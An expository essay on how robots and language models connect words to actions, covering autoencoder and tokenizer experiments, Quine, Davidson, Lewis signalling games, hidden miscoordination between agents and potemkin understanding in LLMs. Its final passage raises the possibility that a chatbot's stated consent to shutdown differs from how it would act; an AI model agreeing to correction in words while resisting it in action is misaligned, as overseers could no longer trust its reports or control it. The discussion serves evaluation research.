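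In one failure, the robot responded to "olive", which the experimenters had listed as a synonym for green, by moving the red cube. The text vector for "olive" mixed yellow with green, and in the robot's adjusted space the region between yellow and green belonged to red. Translating the action back into words would probably expose this mistake. The system described 99% of test actions correctly, so it would very likely describe this one as moving the red cube, which doesn't match "olive".

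### Several descriptions for one action

Yamada's design tied each action to a single description. To change that, Özdemir, Kerzel and Wermter of the University of Hamburg gave every word a synonym, so that each three-word description had eight equivalent versions (*Embodied Language Learning with Paired Variational Autoencoders*, 2021). Their follow-up paper, *Language Model-Based Paired Variational Autoencoders for Robotic Language Learning* (2022), counts any of the eight as correct.

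A variational autoencoder does not assign an input one fixed code. It computes a mean and a spread, then draws a code at random from around the mean:

z = z_mean + z_var · ε

where ε is random noise. The decoder has to produce a suitable description from any point in that small region, which lets one action correspond to several wordings. The binding loss now pulls together the means.

The Hamburg group tested the design on a simulated NICO, a child-sized humanoid robot. The table shows how often each system got every word right when describing unseen combinations.

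| System | 3 cube colours | 6 cube colours | 6 object shapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired autoencoders | 34% | 33% | 65% |
| Variational version | 65% | 62% | 73% |
| Variational version, separate networks for red, green and blue light | 90% | 100% | 92% |

The last row shows that much of the remaining difficulty was in seeing colours and had nothing to do with wording.

Özdemir and colleagues also examined the codes and found that actions described as "push red slowly" had similar codes whether the red cube stood on the left or the right. But the same slow pull on the left cube had very different codes depending on whether the cube was red or yellow. So the descriptions had changed how the system grouped movements. No description mentioned the object's position, and the codes contained no discernible trace of it. The action decoder had to get the position from the camera images, so translating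 an action into words and back can succeed only if the scene is available for the second step.

### One network for both directions

In these systems, an engineer had to choose which encoder to connect to which decoder before each task. Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Flexible Translation between Robot Actions and Language Descriptions*, replaced that choice with a word at the start of the language input, such as "describe" or "execute". A gate then mixes the two inputs into a single shared code:

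h = g ⊙ h_act + (1 − g) ⊙ h_lang

Here h_act and h_lang are processed versions of the action and the language, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The network computes the gate g from both inputs. Each entry of g lies between 0 and 1, so the gate can give more weight to the action in some entries and to the language in others. The system described 93% of test actions correctly, and its movements deviated from the correct joint angles by less than half a percent of their range.

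When Özdemir and colleagues added a second agent on the opposite side of the table, a version of their model trained on both agents described NICO's own actions correctly 81% of the time and the other agent's 65% of the time. They suggest this is because when the other agent pulls a cube towards itself, NICO sees the cube move away, as it does when NICO pushes. People apply "pull" to other people's actions as readily as to their own, so a robot whose concept of pulling depends on its own viewpoint will disagree with a person sitting opposite about which actions count as pulling.

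Another problem is that matching sentences to movements by hand takes work. In *Learning Bidirectional Action-Language Translation with Limited Supervision and Testing with Incongruent Input*, Özdemir, Kerzel and colleagues (2023) trained their system to translate on only some of the 648 training samples, and used the rest to train it to reproduce sentences and movements separately. They also replaced the gate with a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so that each word in the input determines which moments of the action the network draws on most.

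With 20% of the samples paired, the system described every test action correctly. With 10% paired, it described 81% correctly, and with only 7 pairs it described about a third correctly, where guessing would give less than 3%. A few pairs helped a lot, like the short bilingual text that made Armstrong's encyclopaedia readable. The robot's world was very small, though, with 36 distinct meanings to match.

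Özdemir and colleagues also tested the trained system with contradictory input. When it had to describe an action while receiving a description that was wrong in all three words, accuracy fell only from 100% to 95%. It got none right when it had to repeat a sentence while receiving a conflicting action. Contradictory input also raised the error in joint angles when the system carried out instructions, from about 1% to 5% of their range. The difference between describing and repeating may arise because the action input included camera images, which contain everything needed to describe the event, while a sentence omits the cube's position. The network also processes the two inputs differently and was not trained on contradictions, so the result may not generalise. The result is still somewhat reassuring for people who use descriptions to check on a robot, because this system mostly described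 what happened even when the accompanying sentence was false.

### A round trip with recorded human movement

The Hamburg experiments measured each direction separately. Toyoda and colleagues combined the two directions in their 2022 study because they had no fixed scale for judging a generated movement. To evaluate a movement generated from a caption, they translated it back into words and compared the result with the original caption. Their data were motion-capture recordings of 2,721 movements, such as walking, wiping and dancing, with 5,538 captions. They first trained one autoencoder on movements and another on captions, without pairing the data, then linked them using 100 to 500 movement-caption pairs.

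With 500 pairs, the returned captions scored 0.24 on BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, and 0.90 on BERTScore, which compares words using vectors from a language model. The similarity between vectors for whole sentences was 0.62. The maximum for all three measures is 1. At first sight, these scores are consistent with a system that recovers the meaning but not the wording.

However, BERTScore barely distinguished good systems from bad ones. Without the unpaired training, the system produced many movements that the researchers could not tell apart, yet its BERTScore stayed above 99% of what a reference model achieved on real movements. A system that moves the same way for different instructions can't recover them all, so BERTScore must have scored different meanings almost the same. The BLEU score did differ, at 85% of the reference without the unpaired training and 90% with it, though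 BLEU also penalises harmless paraphrases.

### How vision-language-action models turn movement into tokens

Current robots can follow a much wider range of instructions. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and an instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start with a model that already handles images and text, then train it to control a robot. Such a model generates tokens from a fixed vocabulary, but a robot arm needs continuous numbers. The WidowX arm, for example, needs seven at each time step: three to move its hand, three to rotate it, and one to open or close its gripper.

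An action tokenizer converts between the two. Li, Jangir and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Reconstruction*, compare three common kinds:

- Binning divides the range of each number into intervals, typically 256, and gives each interval a token. The robot models RT-1, RT-2 and OpenVLA work this way. Every time step of the WidowX arm takes seven tokens.
- FAST converts a stretch of movement into a combination of frequencies, then assigns single tokens to patterns that occur often.
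- A VQ-VAE learns a codebook, a list of numbered vectors. It encodes a stretch of movement as a vector, replaces that vector with the closest entries in the codebook, and rebuilds the movement from them. The entries' numbers serve as tokens.

The vision-language-action model learns to predict these tokens from the image and the instruction, and the tokenizer turns the predicted tokens back into movement. Some models, such as π0, skip tokens and output continuous movements.

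Engineers usually train or choose the tokenizer first, using only movements, and aim to reconstruct those movements accurately from as few tokens as possible. This is like keeping the reconstruction loss in Yamada's design and leaving out the binding loss. The robot's vocabulary of actions is therefore fixed before any words are involved.

### How much a movement reveals about its verb

Li and colleagues asked whether this procedure discards information that words depend on. Linguists distinguish the manner of an action from its result. "Wipe" mainly describes manner and "clean" mainly describes result, which is why the kitchen robot can wipe a plate without cleaning it. A camera can often show the result, but the manner has to be inferred from the movement.

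They used BridgeV2, a collection of recordings in which people steered a WidowX arm around a tabletop and wrote an instruction for each episode in their own words. Li and colleagues extracted the main verb from each instruction and kept 27,271 episodes with 17 verbs. They then trained classifiers to guess the verb from the arm's movement, from the first and last camera images, or from both. The information that evidence X gives about verb Y is the reduction in uncertainty:

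I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the verb before seeing any evidence, here 2.717 bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. One bit is the uncertainty in a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely.

| Evidence | Information about the verb |
|---|---|
| Movement | 1.260 bits |
| First and last images | 1.483 bits |
| Both | 1.542 bits |

Most of the information is available from either source, but the images add more to the movement (0.282 bits) than the movement adds to the images (0.059 bits). About two-thirds of the movement's added information comes from "move" and "put", which can leave a table looking much the same. The movement adds almost nothing for "fold" because the folded cloth is visible at the end. More than one bit of uncertainty remains even with both sources, perhaps because people often choose freely between "move",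 "put" and "place".

The figure of 0.059 bits depends on comparing the movement with two still images. A full video would show much of the arm's path and might supply some of the same information as the movement.

Li and colleagues then repeated the test on tokenized movements. With all three kinds of tokenizer, a classifier learned less about the verb from the tokens than from the original movement, and the loss generally grew with compression. On a score that weights all 17 verbs equally, the classifier reached 53.0 out of 100 with the original movements, 43.1 with binning, and 34.8 with both one FAST setting and one VQ-VAE setting. A tokenizer trained only to rebuild movements treats errors of the same size alike. Slightly shifting when the gripper closes may blur the difference between pushing and picking up, while a much larger change in the arm's path may make no difference to the verb.

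### Training action codes to support a description

Li and colleagues propose a tokenizer called SALT, which adds a description map to the training of a VQ-VAE:

1. Cut an episode into chunks of eight time steps, and encode each chunk with the codebook.
2. Feed the resulting vectors, in order, to a pretrained model that can generate text, along with a prompt to describe them. This model is frozen, so its parameters never change.
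3. Compute an alignment loss, the average of −log p(w_t) over the words w_t of the instruction that a person wrote for the episode. Here p(w_t) is the probability the frozen model gives each word, based on the action vectors and the words before it. The loss is low when the vectors make the correct instruction likely.
4. Adjust the encoder and codebook to lower L_recon + L_VQ + λL_align. The first term measures errors in the rebuilt movement, the second keeps the encoder's output close to the codebook, and λ sets how much the language counts.
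5. Discard the text model and train the robot's controller on the new tokens in the usual way.

The text model is frozen, so it cannot adapt to the tokenizer's codes. The codes have to work with a model that learned language separately. The tokenizer could still learn unusual vectors that happen to produce the right words.

To test the effect on control, Li and colleagues trained the same small model, with 0.5 billion parameters in its language component, on three sets of tokens. They ran each version 24 times on each of four simulated tasks.

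| Task | SALT | VQ-VAE | FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put the spoon on the towel | 75.0% | 58.3% | 54.2% |
| Put the carrot on the plate | 62.5% | 45.8% | 29.2% |
| Stack the green block on the yellow one | 70.8% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| Put the eggplant in the basket | 79.2% | 33.3% | 20.8% |
| Average | 71.9% | 42.7% | 31.2% |

SALT and the VQ-VAE had the same architecture, training data and number of tokens, and differed only in the alignment loss. SALT was slightly worse at rebuilding movements, with an average error of 0.088 compared with 0.080, so the gain in control came from how the tokenizer grouped movements, not from greater precision.

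Some of SALT's codes were used mostly for particular verbs. For one code, 98% of the chunks came from episodes labelled "flip", whereas the VQ-VAE put nearly all the same chunks under a code that it also used for many other verbs. SALT's code for "turn" also covered episodes with the instruction "lever vertical to front". Those episodes show the same lever-turning action without the word "turn" in their instructions, which suggests that the code reflects the action and not just the label.

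Better verb information may not explain the whole improvement in control. On the score that weights verbs equally, SALT's tokens reached only 39.1, against 37.3 for the VQ-VAE and 53.0 for the original movements. Overall accuracy rose more, from 54.5% to 58.7%, roughly matching the 58.0% for the original movements, so SALT seems to have recovered more about common verbs than about rare ones. Three of the four control tasks also use "put", and "stack" is not among the 17 verbs, so these tasks hardly test whether the robot can tell verbs apart. Grouping movements the way people describe them may simply make the connection between instructions and movements easier to learn. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established a causal mechanism or tested larger models or real robots.

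The experiment shows that action codes shaped by human descriptions can preserve verb distinctions and improve control, but not that the robot's verbs match a person's. A concept also includes expectations about what happens next, and SALT's alignment loss rewards only the right description of a complete episode. *X-Tokenizer* (2026) describes a related tokenizer that aligns its codes with features from a frozen vision-language model. It also trains them to predict the features of the next camera image, so that they carry information about an action's physical consequences.

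Even if a code helps predict the next image, it may not match a human concept in unfamiliar cases. In BridgeV2, the gripper usually stays open while the arm pushes something. A code for "push" could therefore stand for pushing or for moving forward with an open gripper, and the training episodes would do little to distinguish the two. A person would also call it pushing if the arm used a closed gripper or someone used a foot. To find out which concept the robot has, an experimenter would need examples of pushing with a closed gripper and of moving forward with an open gripper without pushing anything.

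## Why successful coordination can hide different meanings

An experimenter can stage a push with a closed gripper to find out what "push" means to a robot. Most people who work with a machine have only a record of completed jobs, in which they said something, the machine acted, and they got the result they wanted. Quine argued in 1960 that no such record, however long, settles what a word means. Some of the doubts he raised turn out to be harmless. A later experiment with software agents produced a more serious case, in which two parties use exactly opposite codes and still always get the result they want.

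### Quine's linguist

*The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Quine's story of a linguist who meets a speaker of a completely unknown language. A rabbit runs past, the speaker says "Gavagai", and the linguist guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit". After learning his words for yes and no, she can ask "Gavagai?" whenever something suitable appears. He says yes to a rabbit of a different colour and no to an owl. Eventually she knows what prompts him to agree or disagree with the sentence. Quine calls this its *stimulus meaning*, and it matches that of "Lo, a rabbit".

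A second linguist suspects that these people don't believe in whole objects, so he writes down "Lo, an undetached rabbit-part". He asks the same questions as the first linguist and gets the same answers, because wherever there is a rabbit, there are also attached rabbit parts, such as an ear. No answer will favour one translation over the other.

Quine argues that a linguist can't rule out "rabbit-part" as the meaning of "gavagai" by pointing to a rabbit's ear, then its foot, and asking whether this gavagai is the same as that one. The linguist has had to translate "is the same as" too, and the speaker's phrase might mean "is part of the same rabbit as". If so, a speaker who uses "gavagai" for rabbit-parts would also correctly answer yes. The philosophers Gareth Evans and Jerry Fodor tried to strengthen the question, while Christopher Hookway and Mark Richard defended Quine, arguing that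 a sufficiently contrived dictionary can fit any answer.

Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Noam Chomsky objected that every scientific theory goes beyond its evidence, yet nobody infers from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine's reply depends on his view that observable behaviour contains all the facts about meaning. Those who reject that view can still accept the weaker conclusion that the same behaviour fits several translations.

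In practice the linguist picks "rabbit". Sacramento State's *Quine's Argument Against the Idea of Linguistic Rules and/or Knowledge* reproduces a passage in which Quine points out that she is assuming the speaker is "enough like us to have a brief general term for rabbits". That assumption is probably true of another human being but less likely to be true of a neural network.

### Two speakers and one rabbit

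Quine's student Donald Davidson thought that a second observer removes some of the doubt. *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (Davidson, 2001) asks what makes a thought be about a cow rather than about something else that causes the thought. The cow, the light from it and the pattern on the retina all come before the thought every time, so a single creature's responses fit each of these causes equally well. If a second person looks at the same cow, lines drawn from each person toward the source of the stimulus cross at the cow. Each person can also see how the other reacts and connect that reaction with the cow. Davidson calls this *triangulation*. He thinks children learn their first words in a similar way, from a teacher who responds both to the object and to the sounds the child makes about it.

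Triangulation rules out the pattern on the retina, because the two people have different retinas. It doesn't rule out rabbit-parts, since the lines from the two people also cross at the rabbit's attached ear. Davidson accepts that some indeterminacy remains, and compares it to the choice between Celsius and Fahrenheit. One interpreter might take "Rome" to refer to Rome, while another might take it to refer to the area 100 miles south of Rome, and take "is a city in Italy" to be true of areas 100 miles south of Italian cities. Every sentence about Rome has the same truth value under both schemes, so either works as long as each interpreter sticks to one.

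Davidson's other example looks more serious. Someone regularly says "blue" of emeralds and other things that most people call green. She may mean green and be right, or mean blue and be wrong about their color. Davidson thinks no fact about the world settles which reading is correct. But on either reading, a listener who knows her habits can work out that a gem she calls "blue" is green.

Armstrong similarly argues that if B's interpretation of A's word predicts the right things in every case, "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit-part" mean the same in the sense that B needs. He adds that people can later use language to imagine and discuss a case that distinguishes the two. He also expects people to converge on roughly shared meanings in ordinary situations, because a warning like "Run, tiger!" has to work at once.

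This seems right for rival concepts that never differ in use, but it doesn't reassure us about those that haven't differed yet, like the two concepts of a clean plate. Davidson's remedy also requires that both parties have the object in view and that each can see how the other reacts.

### Lewis's signalling game

The philosopher David Lewis described the simplest setting in which one party sees and the other acts. Planer and Godfrey-Smith (2020), in *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination*, explain his game using Paul Revere's lanterns. The sexton of a Boston church can see whether the British army is coming by land or by sea, but all he can do is hang lanterns. Revere can prepare the defences, but he sees only the lanterns. The sexton follows a sending rule s, which takes states of the world to signals, and Revere follows a receiving rule r, which takes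 signals to actions. What the defenders do in each state is the composition of the two:

r ∘ s : states → actions

The payoff depends only on this composition. "One if by land, two if by sea" works, and the opposite code would too if both men used it. Each code is a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning neither man can do better by changing his own rule while the other keeps his. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007), most theories of convention share the idea that equally good alternatives exist. Some equilibria are useless. If the sexton hangs one lantern whatever he sees, Revere's best response is to ignore it and prepare for an attack by either route.

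Lewis assumed rational players who know a good deal about each other. Brian Skyrms later showed that natural selection, trial-and-error learning and imitation can produce the same codes. In *David Lewis in the lab*, Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues found that small groups of people can also quickly settle on what signals mean without explicit agreement.

The sexton only sends lantern signals and Revere only receives them, so if their defences are always right, Revere must read the lanterns the way the sexton uses them. When two parties take turns sending and receiving, they can coordinate successfully even if they use the same signal to mean different things, as long as each reads the other's signals correctly.

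### Opposite codes that always work

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) describes a game played by two software agents in separate rooms. In each round, one agent sees a red or green light and sends a signal to the other, which then opens or closes a switch. In one version of the game, both agents gain a point if the switch is opened on red or closed on green, and lose a point otherwise. The sender can't see the switch, the receiver can't see the light, and neither knows which combinations earn a reward. The agents swap roles from round to round.

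Suppose the agents, A and B, have come to use two signals, "ba" and "ku". A sends "ba" on red and "ku" on green, and B does the reverse. Here are all four possible rounds.

| Sender | Light | Signal | What the receiver does | Reward | What the sender would have done on receiving that signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | ba | B opens | +1 | close |
| A | green | ku | B closes | +1 | open |
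| B | red | ku | A opens | +1 | close |
| B | green | ba | A closes | +1 | open |

Agent A associates "ba" with a red light and a closed switch, while agent B associates it with a green light and an open switch. They disagree about every signal in both roles, but the two disagreements cancel out, so they still coordinate successfully. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a *successful misunderstanding*.

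The agents would also draw false conclusions about the game. If A assumes that B reads signals as A does, then when A sees red, sends "ba", and earns a point, it will infer that B closed the switch. A will conclude that closing the switch is right on red, which is the opposite of the truth. If A ever has to work the switch while looking at the light, it will be wrong every time.

A little algebra shows why nothing corrects this. Write f for the rewarded map from states to actions, s_A for A's sending rule and r_A for its receiving rule. A perfect score requires

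r_B ∘ s_A = f and r_A ∘ s_B = f

Neither equation contains both s_A and s_B, so A's sending rule does not constrain B's. With two signals there are two sending rules, and B can settle on A's rule or the opposite one. With three states and three signals there are six rules, and only one matches A's completely.

Now add C, who plays with both. C has to read both agents' signals correctly with a single receiving rule:

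r_C ∘ s_A = f and r_C ∘ s_B = f

If each state has its own signal, both conditions can hold only if s_A = s_B. A newcomer cannot succeed with both members of the pair in the table, because "ba" requires opening the switch when A sends it and closing the switch when B sends it.

### What happened in 1,000 runs

The agents learned by adding up their rewards. A sender kept a total for each combination of light and signal, and a receiver kept one for each combination of signal and action. Both mostly chose what had brought the most reward before, with some random exploration that faded out over the first 5,000 rounds. After 10,000 rounds, Kondylidis and colleagues introduced new partners and ran another 10,000. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs of each experiment.

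| Starting group | Reward | Alignment | Change | Later reward | Later alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 1.00 | 0.48 | a third joins | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Three agents, all interacting | 0.99 | 0.98 | a fourth joins | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Three agents, one pair kept apart | 0.99 | 0.68 | that pair meets | 0.71 | 0.76 |

The figure of 0.48 averages over very different pairs. In about 40% of runs the sender would nearly always have done what the receiver did, and in another 40% it almost never would have. The pairs that already agreed adapted to the third agent, but the pairs with opposite codes mostly did not. The learning rule may partly explain why they failed to recover, since by then the agents had stopped exploring and thousands of past rewards favoured their old habits. People who noticed that a newcomer was confused could ask what was wrong.

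In the group with one pair kept apart, two agents can have identical codes and still be unable to work together. Suppose A and C each play only with B. B has one receiving rule, so A and C must send in the same way, but B may send in the opposite way. If it does, A and C both learn to close the switch on "ba". When A and C meet, A sees red and sends "ba", and C wrongly closes the switch. This also explains the alignment score. If all three pairs agree in half the runs and only one pair in three agrees in the other half, the average is 0.67, close to the 0.68 in the table.

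Adding agents doesn't prevent successful misunderstandings if some of the agents never play each other. When four agents were split into two groups and played only with agents from the other group, about half the runs again ended in successful misunderstandings. The results also held when some rewards were larger than others, and when there were three states and three actions.

### How far this describes people and AI

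The mismatch stays hidden only because A can't see the switch and B can't see the light. If A could see the switch, it would see B open it after a signal that A takes to mean "close", which would be evidence of the mismatch after one round. Davidson's triangle never forms, because there is nothing both agents can see. A person and a robot in the same kitchen are much better placed to notice a mismatch. Someone describing a broken boiler to a text-only assistant is closer to the experiment, because the assistant can't see the boiler or what she does to it, and may learn only that she was satisfied.

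Kondylidis and colleagues use separate rooms as an extreme stand-in for parties whose senses differ greatly. They propose experiments with people as future work, so they haven't shown that people and machines also coordinate successfully while meaning different things.

A complete swap between a person and an AI system also seems unlikely. A person's ways of speaking and listening usually fit together, because she learned both from the same community. In the notation above, r_A ∘ s_A = f. If she also understands her partner's signals correctly, then r_A ∘ s_B = f, so s_B = s_A, which means her partner uses the signals as she does. Kondylidis and colleagues apply this by suggesting a "misunderstanding detection" team of three agents who have all succeeded with one another in every state. Anyone who then succeeds with one member can be assumed to share the team's code. Language models learn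 from many people's writing, which should have a similar effect on common words.

That protection covers only the states the parties have encountered and the distinctions that affect the reward. It also doesn't protect two AI agents that have trained only with each other, because they may never have had another partner.

### Translating by belief

By 2017, researchers were building pairs of agents that learned to coordinate by exchanging vectors nobody could read. In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) set out to translate these messages into English. They had no bilingual speakers or texts in both languages, but they had records of agents playing a game together and of people playing the same game.

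Matching messages by the behaviour they produce can lead to wrong translations, as an example from Andreas and colleagues shows. One language has a name for each of three shapes, and another has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The listener must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" according to the size of the shape. The target is a hexagon, which happens to be large. "Many" is the more accurate translation, but only "few" guarantees that the listener will pull the right lever. A translator who cared only about results would deliberately choose "few", and the listener would act correctly while misunderstanding what the speaker meant.

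Andreas and colleagues instead match messages that lead a listener to the same beliefs about the speaker's situation. Let x_a be what the speaker observes and x_b what the listener observes. The meaning of a message z is the probability it gives to each possible x_a:

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b)

The mismatch between z and a candidate translation z′ is

q(z, z′) = E[ D_KL( β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b) ) ]

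Here D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero when they are identical. E is an average over the situations in which the two messages are likely. The translator picks the z′ with the smallest mismatch.

This criterion ignores what the listener does, but it still limits how much reward translation can lose. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, the speaker sends one message, and the listener chooses the best action given its beliefs. If the mismatch is at most D, translation lowers the expected reward by at most √(2D). This is because the two sets of beliefs differ by at most √(D/2) on average in total variation distance. This difference can distort the listener's estimate of both the native speaker's action and its own, so the loss is at most twice as large. For example, a mismatch of 0.005 lowers the expected reward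 by at most 0.1. Once the mismatch reaches 0.5, the bound is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

The guarantee lets us infer good results from shared beliefs, but not shared beliefs from good results. It also assumes that listeners interpret signals the way speakers of their own language use them. The agents with opposite codes violate this assumption. A sends "ba" on red and B sends "ku", so the belief criterion correctly translates A's "ba" as B's "ku". But if we put that translator between them, B receives "ku" on red and closes the switch, so agents that always succeeded without the translator now fail every time.

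The method worked well in the games about describing colours and birds. The third game, in which two drivers who couldn't see each other had to cross a map without colliding, was harder. To measure understanding, Andreas and colleagues had the listener guess which of two situations a translated message came from, so random guessing would be right half the time. The table covers messages from people, translated for the artificial agent.

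| Method of translation | Correct guesses about the speaker | Games completed |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 50% | 64% |
| Message most often used in similar situations | 45% | 67% |
| Matching beliefs | 61% | 67% |

Matching beliefs gave clearly better guesses than matching by frequency, but the agents completed the same share of games with either method. They completed nearly as many with random translations, so the completion rate is very weak evidence of whether the agent understood anyone. Average reward differed only slightly between the methods, at 1.54 for matching beliefs, 1.49 for matching by frequency and 1.35 for random translation.

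### Checks that expose a hidden difference

Several simple checks follow from these cases. No single check catches everything.

| Check | What it can expose | What can still slip through |
|---|---|---|
| Bring in a partner who has not worked with either party | Opposite codes | A newcomer that learns a separate code for each partner |
| Exchange roles | Wrong reports from a robot that has only ever obeyed | Opposite codes learned while taking turns |
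| Give a party its own signal to act on | Opposite codes | A consistent concept that differs from the other party's |
| Combine familiar words in new ways | Words the receiver ignores, and phrases it has learned whole | A consistent swap of two words |
| Use cases on which rival concepts disagree | Any rival the tester has thought of | Rivals nobody has thought of |

Exchanging roles can miss differences in meaning. A and B did it throughout the experiment and never discovered that their codes were opposite. It helps when a person has always given the instructions and a robot has always carried them out, because those exchanges don't show how the robot uses the same words in its reports. A tester can expose opposite codes within a pair by recording the signal A sends on red and later playing it back to A. A will close the switch, which is the wrong action for red.

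New combinations of familiar words can test whether each word affects the receiver's response. Planer and Godfrey-Smith describe a receiver that gets strings of the letters a and b but attends only to the ratio between them. The order of the letters has no effect on this receiver, however carefully the sender chooses it, and a tester can discover this by rearranging them. Similarly, a robot that has only heard "wipe the plate" and "rinse the glass" may be choosing its action from the noun alone. If so, it would wipe the plate when told to "rinse the plate".

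Cases that separate rival concepts are worth far more than additional ordinary ones. Suppose a tester is weighing two hypotheses about a robot's concept, H₁ and H₂. Each response e multiplies the odds between them by

P(e | H₁) / P(e | H₂)

When both concepts predict the same response, this ratio is 1, so even a thousand successes on such cases do not change the odds. Suppose the robot has two possible responses and makes a random error in 5% of trials, whichever concept it has. A single response to a case on which the concepts disagree shifts the odds by a factor of 0.95/0.05, or 19.

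The tester still has to decide which rival meanings to consider, and Quine's argument allows endlessly many. She can skip those that never differ in use, and should start with those that differ where a mistake would hurt someone. Rival meanings that would not occur to a person are harder to deal with. Quine's linguist could guess at another person's concepts from her own, but a robot may group cases in a way that no human language has a word for. Trying unusual cases at random will catch some of these groupings, but finding one that matters may take many trials.

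## Whether an AI's words and actions express the same concept

Quine's linguist had to work out the meaning of "gavagai" from a stranger's reactions, but someone testing a language model can also ask it for a definition. Suppose the kitchen robot runs on a language model and defines a clean plate as one with too few germs to make anyone ill. That answer would be fairly reassuring from a new kitchen assistant, but it is weaker evidence from the robot, because the model may produce good definitions without using them when it decides which plates to shelve.

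### Why exams work on people

Of the many possible ways to misunderstand a concept, people fall into a few predictable ones. For example, someone who thinks the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will define haikus that way, write them with an extra syllable, and reject correct ones, so one good question exposes the whole misunderstanding. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that exams rely on mistakes being this predictable, and that language models' mistakes may not be.

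Let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, including definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f : X → {0, 1} marks each string as valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions S such that

if f ∈ F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers a keystone correctly must have the concept, because no human misunderstanding fits those answers. This guarantee covers only F_h, the set of interpretations that people might have. If F_l, the set of interpretations that a language model might have, contains others, a model can answer the whole keystone correctly and still have the wrong concept. Mancoridis and colleagues call this *potemkin understanding*, after the fake Potemkin villages. They conclude that exams written for people are valid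 for models if F_l = F_h. But F_l only needs to be a subset of F_h, since misunderstandings that only people have don't affect whether an exam is valid for models.

Without this assumption, we can still expect a model that gets 95% on a random sample of exam questions to get about 95% on other questions of the same kind, but we can't infer from its score what it will do with a poem or a plate.

### Defining a concept and then using it

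Mancoridis and colleagues looked for potemkin understanding by asking seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94% of the time. The table shows how often they then failed to use a concept they had defined correctly.

| Task | Example | Errors | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
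| Classify | Decide whether two words form a slant rhyme | 28% | 24–33% |
| Generate | Construct a game in which a given player has a dominant strategy | 40% | 23–62% |
| Edit | Complete a haiku that has a section missing | 40% | 29–52% |

The published classification figures are twice as high, because Mancoridis and colleagues scaled them so that guessing would score 100%.

In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to rhyme when it had to write in it, and then recognised that its words didn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues think no person would give that combination of answers. The failure to rhyme could also be a lack of skill, since many people who can explain what a circle is and recognise a badly drawn one still draw circles badly.

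They also asked a model for an example or a non-example of a concept, then showed the model its own text in a separate query and asked whether it was an example. The second answer contradicted the first about 11% of the time on average, from under 2% for OpenAI's o3-mini to 32% for GPT-4o. Frequent contradictions suggest that a model has no single stable way of applying the word. Agreement is harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself only about 2% of the time, yet it failed 39% of the generation tasks and 52% of the editing tasks. It may apply some concepts consistently but wrongly, like a robot that pulls when told to push and calls it pushing. Alternatively, it may have failed generation tasks because of their extra constraints.

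A third test needs no human graders. A model that has answered a benchmark question correctly writes five related questions, answers them, and grades its own answers. Claude, for example, correctly answered that two people are third cousins if the grandfather of one's father and the grandfather of the other's mother were brothers, but then failed to confirm that answer. The models also had to write deliberately, slightly wrong answers and grade those, because otherwise a model that approved everything would look consistent. About 31% of the grades differed from the expected ones.

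*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that people, too, can define a concept better than they apply it. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes they think a person with the concept wouldn't make, but they did not give people the same tasks, which is a serious gap in the evidence. Some of the tasks look hard. For the psychology questions, behavioural scientists labelled posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and a student who can define the sunk cost fallacy might well miss it in one of those posts.

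Perhaps a definition alone is too easy a keystone. Mancoridis and colleagues found that also requiring several correct classifications only slightly improved a model's chance of answering ten further questions correctly. But that standard is demanding, since a model with an independent 95% chance of answering each question correctly would get all ten right only about 60% of the time.

The models in these tests date from 2024 and early 2025, so their error rates are weak evidence of how often models from late 2026 make mistakes. The argument about exams doesn't depend on these rates, and it applies to any system whose mistakes might not resemble human ones.

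### Asking again in another language

A model may also give the right answer only because of the question's wording. *Alignment from equivariance II*, a post by the LessWrong user hamishtodd1, proposes asking the question again in another language to separate what a model means from the words it uses. In the simplest version, a tester asks "Should I do X?" in English, has the same model translate the question into German, and asks it again in German. The model passes if it answers "yes" and "ja", or "no" and "nein".

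For questions with longer answers, write A(q) for the model's answer to a question q, and T for translation into German. The model is *language-equivariant* on that question if

A(T(q)) ≈ T(A(q))

Translating the question and then answering it gives the same result as answering it and then translating the answer. The model itself judges whether the two answers are reasonable translations of each other.

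The post proposes the test but doesn't try it, and its author doesn't know how often models would pass. The questions need to have different correct answers, because otherwise a model could pass by saying "yes" and "ja" to everything. Because the same model translates, answers and judges, a mistake in one step can also hide a mistake in another. A model can also pass with a wrong concept, since a robot that calls every shiny plate "clean" in English will probably call it "sauber" in German.

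If a model approves a plan in English but rejects an accurate German translation of it, its answer depends on something other than the plan, which is worth knowing before relying on its advice. If it gives the same answer in both languages, that shows only that two pieces of text agree. The test doesn't show how the model acts.

### When text about an action is evidence about the action

Wentworth (2023), in *Symbol/Referent Confusions in Language Model Alignment Experiments*, warns against treating a model's text about an action as the action. In one example, a user tells a chatbot that she needs to shut it down to adjust its goals, and asks if that is OK. The chatbot agrees, and an observer concludes that the chatbot is *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off.

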